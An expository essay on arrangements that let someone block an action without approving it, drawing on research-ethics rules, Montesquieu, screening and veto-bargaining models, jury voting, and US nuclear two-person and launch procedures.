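# Authority to block without authority to approve, in safety engineering, institutions and AI evaluation

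## The power to block and the power to approve

Many arrangements for preventing harm give a person the authority to stop an action but not to approve it. In the US, before anyone may test a new drug or device on people, the study normally needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee of at least five members whose job is to protect the volunteers. *Review by institution*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 56.112), lets officials of the hospital or university, such as a dean, review the study again and disapprove it even if the board has approved it, but they may not approve a study that the board has not approved.

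So a dean who thinks a trial is too dangerous can end it even if the whole board voted for it, but if the board refuses a trial the dean thinks is promising, the dean can only argue. The same rule applies beyond drug trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which issued it, explained in the preamble that its staff had worked with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to align their rules, and that HHS had adopted an identical provision. The HHS version, *Review by Institution* (45 CFR 46.112), has the same two sentences with "this policy" in place of "these regulations".

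The dean holds a one-sided veto, which is the authority to stop an action without the authority to approve it or make it happen. Approval here means a positive decision that an action needs before it may go ahead. Several other powers look similar, and most of them appear elsewhere in the same rulebook, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Institutional Review Boards* (1981).

The weakest power is advice. A board may invite outside experts to help with a complicated study, but they cannot vote. Even when an expert is right to be alarmed, the study still goes ahead if the board's members are unpersuaded.

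The board itself may approve a study, require changes as a condition of approval, or disapprove it. Outside the expedited procedure, approval requires a majority of the members present at a meeting. The board therefore has the power to approve as well as to block, though people might well call its refusal a veto in ordinary speech.

A veto stands until someone with the authority to lift it does so, whereas a delay runs out or passes the question to somebody else. Boards have a fast track, called expedited review, for minor changes and for listed kinds of research with minimal risk. One experienced member can handle such a case alone, with every power of the board except disapproval. This reverses the dean's position, since the reviewer can approve a study but not block it. A reviewer who dislikes the study can only delay it. Under *Expedited Review*, the procedure at the University of Missouri–Kansas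 City, the reviewer refers any such study to the full board. This arrangement makes sense for low-risk research because a mistaken approval should do little harm, while the power to disapprove would let one person stop a study by mistake.

Joint consent is the easiest arrangement to confuse with a one-sided veto. It is a rule under which two or more parties must all agree, so each can block and none can act alone. A cheque that requires two signatures is an example. By contrast, the study does not need the dean's agreement, at least under the federal rule, which provides only that approved research "may be subject to" further review. If a university makes the dean's signature compulsory, the arrangement becomes joint consent between board and dean. The dean's title and ability to refuse are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to classify the power, which depends on whether a board-approved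 study can proceed when the dean neither signs nor refuses.

### Montesquieu's distinction

The idea is much older than research ethics. Montesquieu distinguished the two powers in *Spirit of Laws* (Book XI, chapter 6, on the constitution of England), where he considered how much power to give a hereditary nobility. He worried that the nobles would follow their own interests, above all in laws on "supplies", the money voted to the government. For such laws he gave them "the power of rejecting, and not that of resolving". Resolving meant ordering something by one's own authority, or amending what others had ordered. Rejecting, in French the *faculté d'empêcher* (power of preventing), meant annulling someone else's resolution. His example was the tribunes of Rome, the magistrates who protected the common people against the senate and the consuls.

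Montesquieu's reason for separating the power to block from the power to approve is still the main one. He thought the nobles needed a way to stop laws that would injure them, but he would not let them write those laws because they stood to gain from them. He thought the king also needed a veto, because the legislature would otherwise soon take his powers, but that letting him make laws by his own authority would end liberty.

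Montesquieu counts the power to amend as part of the power to resolve, so on his terms a review board that can require changes to a study has more than a veto. A dean who can only block a trial informally has more than a veto too, if the dean lets the investigators know that the trial will survive if they drop the high-dose group. Someone who formally has only the power to block can bargain with it, and so regain some of the power to amend that the rule withheld.

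Montesquieu wrote that a person with the power of rejecting may also have a right of approving, but that this approval only declares an intention not to reject. This explains how the dean's power can be one-sided even though the American rule speaks of officials giving "approval or disapproval". Unless the institution has made the dean's signature compulsory, signing gives the study no permission it lacked, though other people may take the signature as evidence that a second careful reader was satisfied.

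The tribunes could also call the people's assembly and propose laws, so their power was limited to blocking only when it came to the acts of others. Montesquieu had reservations about this power, calling it "faulty" because the tribunes could halt the execution of a decision as well as the making of a law. He thought execution consisted mostly of momentary operations, which have limits of their own. A bill is unchanged by a month's delay, but an army halted halfway across a river is in a worse position than on either bank. Rousseau complained, in the Standard Ebooks text of the *Social Contract*, that the tribunes gradually usurped excessive power, which ended up protecting the emperors who destroyed the republic.

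Montesquieu also saw the danger of deadlock. He wrote that powers that can all stop one another should naturally come to "a state of repose or inaction", but that the course of human affairs would force them to move together. That is only a hope, and it fails whenever one of the parties is content for nothing to happen.

### Three questions for any arrangement

Most cases can be classified by asking what happens if the veto holder is silent, who else must approve, and who can lift the veto. The table gives the answers for the three parties from the research rules.

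| Party | If the party is silent | Who else must say yes | Who can lift a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional officials | The study may start on the board's approval, unless the institution requires their signature | The review board | The officials themselves; the federal rules name nobody else |
| Review board | The study may not start | No other reviewer under these rules, though officials may still disapprove | The board, after changes or a reply from the investigator; in some cases a second board can approve instead |
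| Invited expert | The board votes as usual | The review board | There is no refusal to lift; the board may disregard the advice |

The board's refusal is less final than it looks in the last column. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a board that disapproves a study must give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond. The FDA's *Institutional Review Boards Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) adds that nothing in the regulations prohibits taking a refused study to a second board, which should receive the first board's reasons. However, an outside board generally may not review a study at an institution that has its own board unless the institution or its board agrees in writing. The FDA can also waive the review requirement for particular research if a sponsor applies.

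None of those procedures applies to the officials. Part 56, the set of rules that governs the boards, does not require them to give the investigator written reasons or a hearing. An institution may well offer both under its own policy. But under the federal text, the officials have fewer duties when using their narrower power, and an investigator has no federal way to get around a dean's refusal at that institution.

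### Errors, defaults and safe states

A veto holder can make two kinds of error. A false veto blocks an action that should have gone ahead, as when a bank's fraud filter declines a genuine card payment because the customer is on holiday. A missed veto allows an action that should have been stopped, as when the same filter lets a thief buy a television. The customer complains about the declined payment at once but may not notice the theft until the next statement. In other settings, the false veto is harder to notice. Most patients who never received a useful drug because somebody refused the trial will never know.

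The FDA advises against one kind of false veto in emergency treatment. Its rules exempt an institution's first emergency use of an experimental product from prior review if the patient's situation is life-threatening, no standard acceptable treatment exists, and the review board receives a report within five working days. Later uses normally need prior review, but the FDA considers it inappropriate to deny a second emergency treatment only because the board has no time to meet.

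The default is what happens if the veto holder does nothing. If a school requires a parent's signed slip for a trip, the default is no, because a child without one can't go. A magazine subscription that renews each year unless the reader cancels has a default of yes. A single drug trial can involve both defaults. HHS's *Operation Trialblazer* notes that the company's application to the regulator takes effect 30 days after receipt if the regulator does nothing, but the trial cannot start until a review board approves it. The department estimates that board approval, contract negotiation and other requirements can add up to 13 months before the first patient enrols, though it does not say how much of that time is due to the boards.

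Whether a default of no is cautious depends on whether stopping leaves the system in a safe state, meaning one in which it can be left without harm. A lift stopped at a floor with its doors open is in a safe state, but a lift stuck between floors with a sick passenger inside is not. Refusing a study before it begins usually leaves everyone where they were, but waiting harms a dying patient, and the emergency exemption exists for such cases.

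Stopping a study that has already begun is harder, because some volunteers may depend on the treatment. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a board may suspend or terminate its approval of research that breaks the board's requirements or has been associated with unexpected serious harm. Investigators who spot an immediate hazard may change the study first and obtain approval afterwards. When a board has broken the rules, the regulator may make it withhold approval from new studies or close existing studies to new volunteers. The regulator may also require an end to studies already under way, but only where ending them would not endanger the volunteers. This condition is a practical answer to Montesquieu's objection to the tribunes, because it keeps the power to interrupt but limits it where using it could hurt people.

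### When silence has the effect of approval

The first two questions have to be asked together. Suppose the dean never opens the file on a new trial. Under the present rule, the trial has still been examined, because either a majority of the members present at a board meeting had to vote for it or an experienced member had to approve it on the fast track. The dean's inaction means one less chance of catching a mistake, but the board's approval still stands.

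Suppose the university could abolish the board and keep everything else, including the dean's right to object. The dean would still have the right to stop studies and no right to approve them, but every study the dean did not stop would go ahead without anyone else's agreement. Not blocking a study would then have the effect of approving it, and the volunteers would be no better protected because the dean had never formally approved it.

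Approval by silence is arguably worse than open approval, because silence carries so little information. A dean who raises no objection to a protocol may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, skimmed it, or been on leave. A signature doesn't prove that anyone read carefully either, but it identifies a person who claims to have decided. The same problem arises when a regulator's time to object runs out, or when an AI reviewer can reject another system's output but has no way to accept it. Withholding the power to approve from any of these reviewers prevents their silence from acting as approval only if someone else must still approve.

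## How a veto changes the errors of a decision

Suppose a review board must approve every drug trial, and a dean is then given the right to block trials. For a fixed set of proposals, such as all the trials investigators submit in one year, let A be the set the board approves and V the set the dean blocks. The trials that go ahead are those in A but not in V. All of them were already in A, so the dean can only remove trials from the approved list.

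The same pile divides into H, the trials that somebody ought to stop, and G, the trials that ought to go ahead. Without the dean, the harmful trials that go ahead are those in both A and H. The dean's veto removes any of these that are also in V, so their number falls or stays the same. The good trials that fail to start without the dean are those in G that the board refused. The dean cannot approve these, and every good trial that the dean blocks joins them. So if the proposals and everyone else's behaviour stay fixed, adding a veto cannot increase the number of missed harms or reduce the number of wrongly blocked proposals.

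The proof does not depend on the dean's judgement. A dean who objects at random, or who dislikes cardiologists, still cannot start a dangerous trial that the board refused. Such a dean can only add errors by blocking safe trials, and could block every one the board approved. A power only to approve has the opposite effect. If the dean could start trials without the board but could not block them, the list of approved trials could only grow, so missed harms could not fall and wrongly blocked trials could not rise. Someone who holds both powers can make either kind of error worse.

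Whether a veto is worth having depends on how many harmful and good trials it blocks, and on how much harm or good each would do. Suppose the board approves 100 trials, ten of them harmful, and the dean blocks six of the harmful ones along with nine good ones. Four harmful trials go ahead instead of ten, but nine good trials are lost. The veto is worthwhile if a harmful trial does more than one and a half times as much damage as a good trial does good. If stopping a trial itself hurts people, as when volunteers lose a treatment halfway through, that damage also counts against the veto.

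### Screens in a row and screens side by side

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, used probabilities to model this trade-off, asking how the arrangement of the people who judge projects affects the two errors. In what they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every judge accepts it. In a polyarchy, one acceptance is enough, as when a founder is turned down by one bank and borrows from another.

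Suppose two judges, or screens, each accept a given project with probability p, independently of each other. In a hierarchy, the project goes ahead only if both accept it, which has probability p². In a polyarchy, it goes ahead unless both reject it, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². The table shows the results for these two arrangements and two others when each screen passes 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones.

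| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One screen | 90% | 20% |
| Two screens, both must accept | 81% | 4% |
| Two screens, one acceptance is enough | 99% | 36% |
| One screen, plus a veto holder who reads half of what it accepts | 85.5% | 12% |
| Three screens, two must accept | 97.2% | 10.4% |

A hierarchy of two screens accepts 9 percentage points fewer of the good projects and 16 points fewer of the bad ones than a single screen does, and a polyarchy accepts more of each by the same amounts. The amounts match because p² and 2p − p² both differ from p by p(1 − p). If good and bad projects are equally common, the hierarchy does best when a bad project loses more than 9/16 of what a good one earns, and the polyarchy does best when it loses less than that.

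Bad projects are often much rarer than that, which weakens the case for a second compulsory check. If one proposal in twenty is bad, then with the same screens the hierarchy does better only when a bad project does at least 10.7 times as much harm as a good one does good. A badly run drug trial could easily reach that ratio, but an ordinary bank loan probably would not.

The row with the half-reading veto holder is closer to the dean's position. A dean who opens every file and judges as well as the board produces the hierarchy's figures, since a file survives only if neither rejects it. If the dean opens every other file, the unread half needs only the board's approval, and the share of bad trials that go ahead triples from 4% to 12%. The increase occurs because unread files go ahead by default, and it can't be seen from a rule that merely gives the dean a right to object.

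In the last row, a majority of three has lower rates of both errors than a single screen. A veto cannot reduce both errors because it can only reject projects, while an extra vote can also save a good project that one judge misread. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, treated a committee's level of consensus as a choice that involves weighing the two errors against each other and more thorough evaluation against its cost. A committee of three needs more readings than a two-level hierarchy, where the second level reads only what the first has passed.

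All the figures in the table assume that the two screens make mistakes independently. If both rely on the same misleading summary, the second may catch nothing that the first missed. Automatic shutdown systems have the same problem. The weaker subset result, that the second screen will not let more harm through, still holds.

### Trying again, and refusing all but one

A refusal does less good if the proposer can resubmit the same item. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of bad items and reviews each submission independently. The chance of stopping the same bad item five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the item has a 41% chance of getting through within five tries and a 90% chance within 22. Resubmission turns a single reviewer into the equivalent of a polyarchy, where an item passes if any one of several judgements accepts it.

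Assuming that tries are independent overstates the proposer's chances when the reviewer remembers the item or makes the same judgement every time, because that reviewer will refuse it again. But a proposer who can alter the item between tries may do better than independence implies, by changing whatever seemed to prompt the last refusal while keeping the harmful part. The obvious remedy is to tell later reviewers about earlier refusals, as the FDA advises for studies that go to a second board. Banning resubmission would also work, but a good proposal refused by an inattentive reviewer would then have no second chance.

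Resubmission reduces the benefit of a veto but does not reverse it, since the item would have passed on the first try if nobody could refuse it. Selective refusal can reverse it. The subset proof assumes that blocking one proposal has no effect on the others, which is reasonable for drug trials but false when several proposals compete for one place.

A search committee must fill one post and finds four candidates acceptable. It sends its favourite to the provost, who can refuse candidates but cannot appoint anyone. The provost refuses the first three, and the fourth gets the job. The provost used only the power to block, and the committee did approve of the winner, yet the provost chose which of the four acceptable candidates was appointed. If the fourth candidate embezzles research funds and the favourite would not have, the veto has caused harm.

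This works only if the provost can refuse often enough and the committee has to appoint somebody. With one refusal instead of three, the provost could reject the worst candidate but would have to accept the committee's next choice. If the post can stay empty, the committee can stop sending names. Both limits make the veto less useful for selecting a candidate, though a committee that leaves the post empty has to manage without anyone in it.

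### Proposals written to survive a veto

Proposers can also change a proposal before anyone refuses it. The standard model comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), a study of local referendums on public spending. An official, called the agenda setter, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law fixes in advance. The official wants as large a budget as possible and knows what the voters want.

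Suppose the median voter in a school district would like to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is zero, the superintendent can get $20 million, because the voter finds that no worse than closing the schools, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. With a fallback of $6 million, the most the superintendent can get is $14 million. The highest budget the voter will accept is as far above the voter's ideal as the fallback is below it. Romer and Rosenthal proved that, even when voters' tastes are more varied, lowering a fallback that is already below the median ideal never reduces the budget voters approve and may raise it.

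They concluded that voters may be better off if the official can raise some taxes without asking them, a result they called "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". If the superintendent in the same district can spend $8 million without a vote and needs approval only for more, the fallback is $8 million, and the highest budget that can pass is $12 million. The voters have given up part of their veto, but the budget is $8 million closer to what the median voter wants, because rejecting the superintendent's proposal no longer means closing the schools.

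Oregon later provided a test of this theory. Before 1987, the fallback if voters rejected a school district's budget was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" kept the fallback at or above the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The evidence comes from one state, and two of the researchers had devised the theory, but the effect was in the direction they had predicted, and individual districts did not choose the rule change.

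The US president's veto over legislation works in a similar way. Congress must pass a bill, and while Congress is in session, a bill that the president neither signs nor returns becomes law after ten days (Sundays excepted). Ignoring overrides, suppose Congress wants to give an agency $10 billion, the president wants $4 billion, and the agency gets nothing without a bill. If the president objects equally to spending too much and too little, any figure up to $8 billion is no worse than nothing, so Congress passes $8 billion. The veto has cut the budget by a fifth without being used. A president who wanted $15 billion would gain nothing from the veto, because blocking the $10 billion would leave the agency with no money.

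Counting refusals does not measure a veto's influence, because political scientists generally believe that the threat of a veto also affects policy (McCarty 2002). In the simple model, the president never refuses anything because Congress knows exactly what the president will accept. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) reviews extensions of this model. Uncertainty is one natural reason for real vetoes. If Congress does not know how much the president will tolerate, a refusal may persuade it that the limit is lower than it thought. *Veto bargaining* (Cameron 2000) examines how presidents used both threats and actual vetoes when the other party controlled Congress.

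Investigators who expect the dean to veto a dangerous dose may drop it before they submit the trial, which prevents harm and leaves no refusal on record. But they may also attach the dose to a treatment the hospital badly needs, so that the dean has to accept both or lose both. The dean's poor fallback then gives the investigators the same advantage over the dean that the superintendent had over the voters.

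### When every juror has a veto

The people who approve may adjust to a veto as well. The best-known argument concerns juries that must be unanimous to convict, a case of joint consent. If jurors vote on the evidence as they see it, the requirement protects the innocent for the same reason that a hierarchy passes few bad projects. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argued that this reasoning fails when jurors consider how their own votes affect the verdict.

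A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, because otherwise someone else has already blocked the conviction. So a juror who privately leans towards innocence should consider the case in which everyone else votes to convict. They would presumably do so because most of them saw signs of guilt, and their combined evidence may well outweigh one person's doubt. The juror therefore has a reason to vote for conviction despite the doubt. But the other jurors can reason in the same way, so their votes are weaker evidence than they appear.

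The model's equilibrium is where these two considerations balance. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, each juror privately sees a clue that is right 70% of the time, and the jurors do not talk. They consider the two kinds of wrong verdict equally bad, and the defendant is acquitted unless every juror votes to convict. Anyone with a guilty clue votes to convict. Let s be the chance that a juror with an innocent clue also votes to convict. Each juror then votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability b = 0.7 + 0.3s and an innocent one with probability a = 0.3 + 0.7s. With n jurors, a juror with an innocent clue is indifferent between the two votes when 0.3 × bⁿ⁻¹ = 0.7 × aⁿ⁻¹. The left side is the probability, given that juror's clue, that the defendant is guilty and all the other jurors vote to convict. The right side is the same probability for an innocent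 defendant. Solving for s gives the following results.

| Jurors | Those with an innocent clue who vote to convict | Innocent convicted if everyone follows their clue | Innocent convicted if jurors reason strategically | Guilty acquitted if jurors reason strategically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 2.7% | 14% | 50% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.07% | 19% | 49% |
| 12 | 82% | less than 0.0001% | 21% | 48% |

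Adding jurors, each with a veto, makes an innocent defendant slightly more likely to be convicted. A jury of twelve that convicts on seven votes does far better because jurors have no reason to vote against their clues. It convicts 3.9% of the innocent and acquits 12% of the guilty. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that many voting rules, including simple majority, produce much lower rates of both errors than unanimity.

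The size of the effect depends on how sure the jurors want to be. If each insists on being 90% sure of guilt, a unanimous jury of twelve in the same model convicts only about 0.5% of innocent defendants, but it also acquits 86% of guilty ones. Real jurors also talk before they vote. If they all honestly report what they saw, nobody has to infer the others' evidence from their votes, and jurors largely lose the incentive to vote against their own evidence. If a real jury cannot agree, there may be a new trial, which gives the prosecution another chance to convict.

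Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in a laboratory. The experimenters picked one of two jars at random, and each subject privately drew a ball whose colour matched the jar 70% of the time. Groups of three or six then voted on which jar it was. One answer stood for conviction and needed a majority or a unanimous vote, depending on the session. In some sessions, subjects took a straw poll before voting.

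Many subjects did vote strategically. Under unanimity without a straw poll, those whose ball pointed to innocence voted to convict about 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. The theory predicts 31% and 65%. The rate therefore rose with group size, as predicted, but by less than half the predicted amount.

The theory was less accurate about group verdicts, because unanimity produced fewer wrong convictions than majority rule. The model predicts this for groups of three, with rates of 14% under unanimity and 22% under majority rule, but it predicts the reverse for groups of six, 19% against 7%. Much of the difference arises because fewer people voted strategically than the model predicts. If 48% of those with an innocent clue vote to convict, instead of the predicted 65%, the chance that all six convict an innocent defendant falls from 19% to about 7%. Under unanimity,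 careless votes to acquit also matter more than careless votes to convict, because one vote to acquit is enough to prevent a conviction. The experiment supports Feddersen and Pesendorfer's account of how people reason about a shared veto, but not their conclusion that this reasoning leads to more convictions of innocent people, at least in small groups.

The dean's veto creates a similar temptation for the review board, which may approve a doubtful trial because the dean will look at it later, much as two people who guard a nuclear weapon may come to rely on each other. How careless the board can become before the veto's benefit is lost depends on what share of harmful trials the dean stops. Suppose the board alone would pass 20% of harmful trials. If the dean stops 80% of those the board passes, the volunteers are no worse off even if the board approves every trial unread. If the dean stops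 only 30%, the benefit is gone once the board passes 29% of harmful trials.

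## Two-person rules for nuclear weapons

The US Air Force tries never to leave one person alone with a nuclear weapon. Its Two-Person Concept requires at least two authorized people to be present at all times, each able to spot a mistake or an unauthorized act by the other. The instruction *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020, amended 2022) defines the purpose as denying a lone individual access to the weapon, so that nobody has the opportunity to tamper with it undetected. Another passage gives a more modest aim, to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such acts.

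Each member of the two-person team must know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. A rule that only required a second person to be present would be much weaker, because a colleague who had never seen the procedure could watch a technician connect the wrong cable and notice nothing. Both members must also be trained, authorized by their commander, and certified under a programme that continuously evaluates the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons.

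Each team member must take "immediate, positive steps" to stop a wrong act, so either can veto what the other does. But their agreement doesn't authorize an act, so two sergeants who open a warhead without orders have broken the rules even if both agreed to do it.

The rule applies inside marked areas called no-lone zones. A guard who controls the entrance cannot count as the second person for somebody inside. An electrician without the right qualifications may go in to do a specific job, but only with two qualified escorts who would notice if the work went wrong. A lone person violates the rule as soon as they have been close enough to a weapon for long enough to tamper with it, whether or not anyone touched it. Someone in a larger team may use a lavatory alone inside the zone if the lavatory gives no access to the weapon.

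Airmen may depart from the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon, but they must report doing so. If the building is on fire, for example, waiting for a second person does not keep the weapon safe. War-plan exercises do not count as emergencies.

Two people can also conspire, so the Air Force divides some launch functions between separate components to ensure that no two-person team ever has access to the whole function. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), people with access to secrets about how someone might deliberately set off a weapon without authority also cannot serve on any team with access to a weapon.

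### Launching a Minuteman missile

A launch of the Minuteman III, the US land-based intercontinental missile, begins with the president. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a critic of US launch policy, described the process in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018). The president would normally confer with senior advisers over a secure line and then choose a war plan. The Pentagon's war room would ask the president for an identifying code and send the launch order within a couple of minutes. The order, which is shorter than a tweet, specifies the plan and the start time, and contains one code to unlock the weapons and another to prove that the order is genuine.

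Two officers receive the order in an underground launch control centre. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the Cold War procedure at one such centre, Delta One. An alarm sounded and a coded message came over the loudspeaker. After checking that the message was authentic, the officers opened a small red safe and each took a launch key. The commander called out the codes while the deputy verified and repeated them, then both turned their keys in unison. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. For the Titan II, an older missile, the *Launch Checklist* required the officers to turn their keys within two seconds of each other and hold them for five seconds or until the sequence started.

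When a missile crew turns its keys, it only sends a "launch vote" to the missiles. A launch takes votes from two separate crews, according to Wiese in *The myth of the big red button*, an article from the public affairs office of a missile wing in Wyoming. In the Cold War procedure, the second vote could also come from an airborne command centre.

Other crews can try to block a launch as well as vote for it. The U.S. Air Force's *Department of the Air Force Guidance Memorandum to DAFMAN 91-118* (2023) requires every launch control point to be able to inhibit action if someone issues an unauthorized critical signal. Older systems need not meet newer design criteria, so this does not prove that Minuteman crews have that power. But Wiese, who interviewed the officer in charge of the wing's codes, indirectly confirms that they do by reporting that if one centre tries to inhibit an authorized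 launch, several others can override it.

It is less clear what happens if nobody cancels an unauthorized command. Blair claimed in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* that the missiles would wait about 30 minutes for a crew to cancel it and then launch, which would treat silence as assent after a very short deadline. He was writing about a fault in October 2010 that cut 50 missiles off from their controllers for 45 minutes, during which no crew could have cancelled a command. An illicit command would still have needed valid unlock codes, and Blair acknowledged that the Pentagon dismissed his scenario. Cronk (2010), in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*, reported an Air Force spokesman's assurance that the public was never in danger. Neither that assurance nor Wiese's article addresses the 30-minute timer.

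### Who can refuse

Both officers must turn their keys to send their crew's launch vote, so either can stop it by leaving a key unturned. Even together they cannot authorize a launch, because they do not have the unlock code until the order arrives. Carrying out the order therefore requires their joint consent, but only someone else can give it.

One officer's refusal would probably not stop a valid order. Delta One had ten missiles and a squadron has 50, which implies five crews per squadron. According to the Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*, a crew can vote on any missile in its squadron. If two votes are enough to launch, four of the five crews would have to withhold theirs to prevent it, and an aircraft might still supply the missing vote.

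The officers also have no right to refuse a valid order, since they have authority to stop only incorrect and unauthorized acts. Wiese notes that the reliability programme screens out both people who might launch without an order and people less likely to turn their keys when ordered. The Air Force wants officers who will always block an unauthorized launch and never block an authorized one. The officers tell the two apart by checking codes.

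The codes show where an order came from, but not whether it is wise or whether the attack it answers is a false alarm. Only the president could have prevented those mistakes. The Department of Defense describes the president as the sole authority for using nuclear weapons. Blair explained that advisers may try to change the president's mind, but not even the defence secretary has to confirm the order. The two-person rule therefore covers an airman working on a single warhead but not the president's decision to fire hundreds.

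Blair reviewed several proposals to change this. Under one, by Betts and Waxman, the defence secretary would have to confirm that an order for first use of nuclear weapons came from the president, and the attorney general would have to certify that it was legal. A bill by Markey and Lieu would forbid first use unless Congress had declared war and specifically authorized it. Blair thought the legal certificate could become a formality, and that Congress might take too long if an enemy were about to strike. Both proposals concern first use. A president deciding whether to retaliate may have six minutes or less, which leaves little time for a second person to form a judgement.

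One serving and one former head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, had said officers could refuse an illegal order. Blair found this unconvincing, partly because the Pentagon sends the order straight to the firing crews. A general who objected could try to send a termination order, but it would almost certainly arrive too late.

### Never launching wrongly, always launching when ordered

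The missile officers in Wiese's article have two conflicting goals. They aim to prevent any launch the president has not ordered and to carry out any launch the president has ordered. Each added veto makes an unordered launch easier to prevent but an ordered launch harder to carry out.

To see how sharp the conflict is, suppose that each of five crews has a 10% chance of failing to vote after a valid order, because of damage, lost communications or refusal, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of voting for a launch that nobody ordered. These numbers are illustrative. If the crews behave independently, the chances of blocking a valid launch and of allowing an unordered one depend on how many votes the missiles need.

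| Votes needed from five crews | Chance that a valid order fails | Chance of a launch nobody ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 1 in 200 |
| 2 | 0.05% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| 5 | 41% | 1 in a million billion |

Requiring votes from two of the five crews instead of one makes an unordered launch 500 times less likely, and a valid order still fails less than once in 2,000 attempts. Requiring all five would give every crew a veto, and about two in five valid orders would fail. Letting any two crews launch avoids most of the trade-off between these risks, but only if the crews' errors are independent, and a forged order with matching codes could deceive all five.

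Under the U.S. Air Force criteria, nuclear-armed aircraft with several crew members must have separate consent controls that different people operate. If consent lapses, arming and release stop until the crew restores it, so a crew member can withdraw consent until the weapon leaves the aircraft. But if the Air Force intends one person to fly such an aircraft in combat, a bypass lets that person consent alone. The design must make it impossible to set the bypass in flight, so someone must set it before take-off.

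### When the second person is asleep

The two-key system also depends on both officers being awake. Blair (2015) wrote that Minuteman crews had long slept on duty in violation of the two-person rule, and that the Air Force had knowingly ignored it. In the 1970s, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, decided to let crews nap because it wanted to save money by having fewer crews go on alert more often.

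That was dangerous because the officer who stayed awake would be alone with the launch equipment. According to the command's own history, which Blair quotes, the command addressed this by removing the missiles' enabling code from the launch centres. After the change in 1977, a crew could enable the missiles only with a code that arrived in the launch order. Blair says that until then the code was eight zeros and every crew knew it. The Air Force denies that anyone ever used such a code to enable or launch a missile.

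The new arrangement depended less on one officer watching the other, but some crews still broke its rules. Officers could nap one at a time, and only when the centre's blast door was closed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* described two cases in which crews deliberately left the door open while one officer slept.

### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

In August 2007, a series of checks failed. Airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, which was to carry them to Barksdale in Louisiana for retirement. None of the missiles should have had nuclear warheads, but the six under one wing did. The bomber stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require and flew to Barksdale the next day. Nobody noticed the warheads for about 36 hours, until a crew at Barksdale came to unload the missiles.

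The Air Force's investigation found that the crews who took the missiles out of storage had not verified what the missiles carried. The bomber's navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, which were the harmless ones. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) that people at Minot had departed from the formal scheduling process. It traced the wider problem to more than a decade of declining attention to the nuclear mission.

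Several groups could have stopped the move without anyone's permission by checking the missiles properly. Each seems to have assumed that the previous group had identified them correctly, so they had no reason to apply the special rules for nuclear weapons. These rules include the Two-Person Concept, which offers little protection when neither person knows that a nuclear weapon is present.

### Why an extra guard may not help

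The political scientist Scott Sagan had already described how people in such a system can come to rely on each other. His paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) examined whether more guards make nuclear facilities more secure. One danger is what he called social shirking, where each guard does less because somebody else also seems to be responsible. Another is overcompensation, where managers take more risks with the system because they believe the extra protection has made it safer.

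A third problem is that a new guard may help steal a weapon. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, a site with 50 guards has about a 5% chance of employing at least one, and a site with 100 has nearly a 10% chance. This matters most if one guard can do the damage alone. The Two-Person Concept reduces the danger because an extra team member gains no power to act without a partner. It does much less to prevent shirking, since having a partner might tempt someone to pay less attention.

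Sagan explains how redundancy can fail, but not how often. Nuclear incidents are too rare and too secret to provide good statistics. Hospitals have more data, because many require two nurses to check a child's medicine before one gives it.

Westbrook and colleagues studied this practice in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021). Observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

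The researchers distinguished independent checks from primed ones. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without hearing the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as by holding up a syringe and asking, "That's five millilitres, isn't it?" Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made an independent check for 36 of these (1%), a primed check for 3,296 (92%), and an incomplete check or none for the other 231.

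For these doses, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study found no clear benefit, though it could not rule out a useful one. It included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works. It does show that a rule requiring two checkers may hardly ever produce two independent checks.

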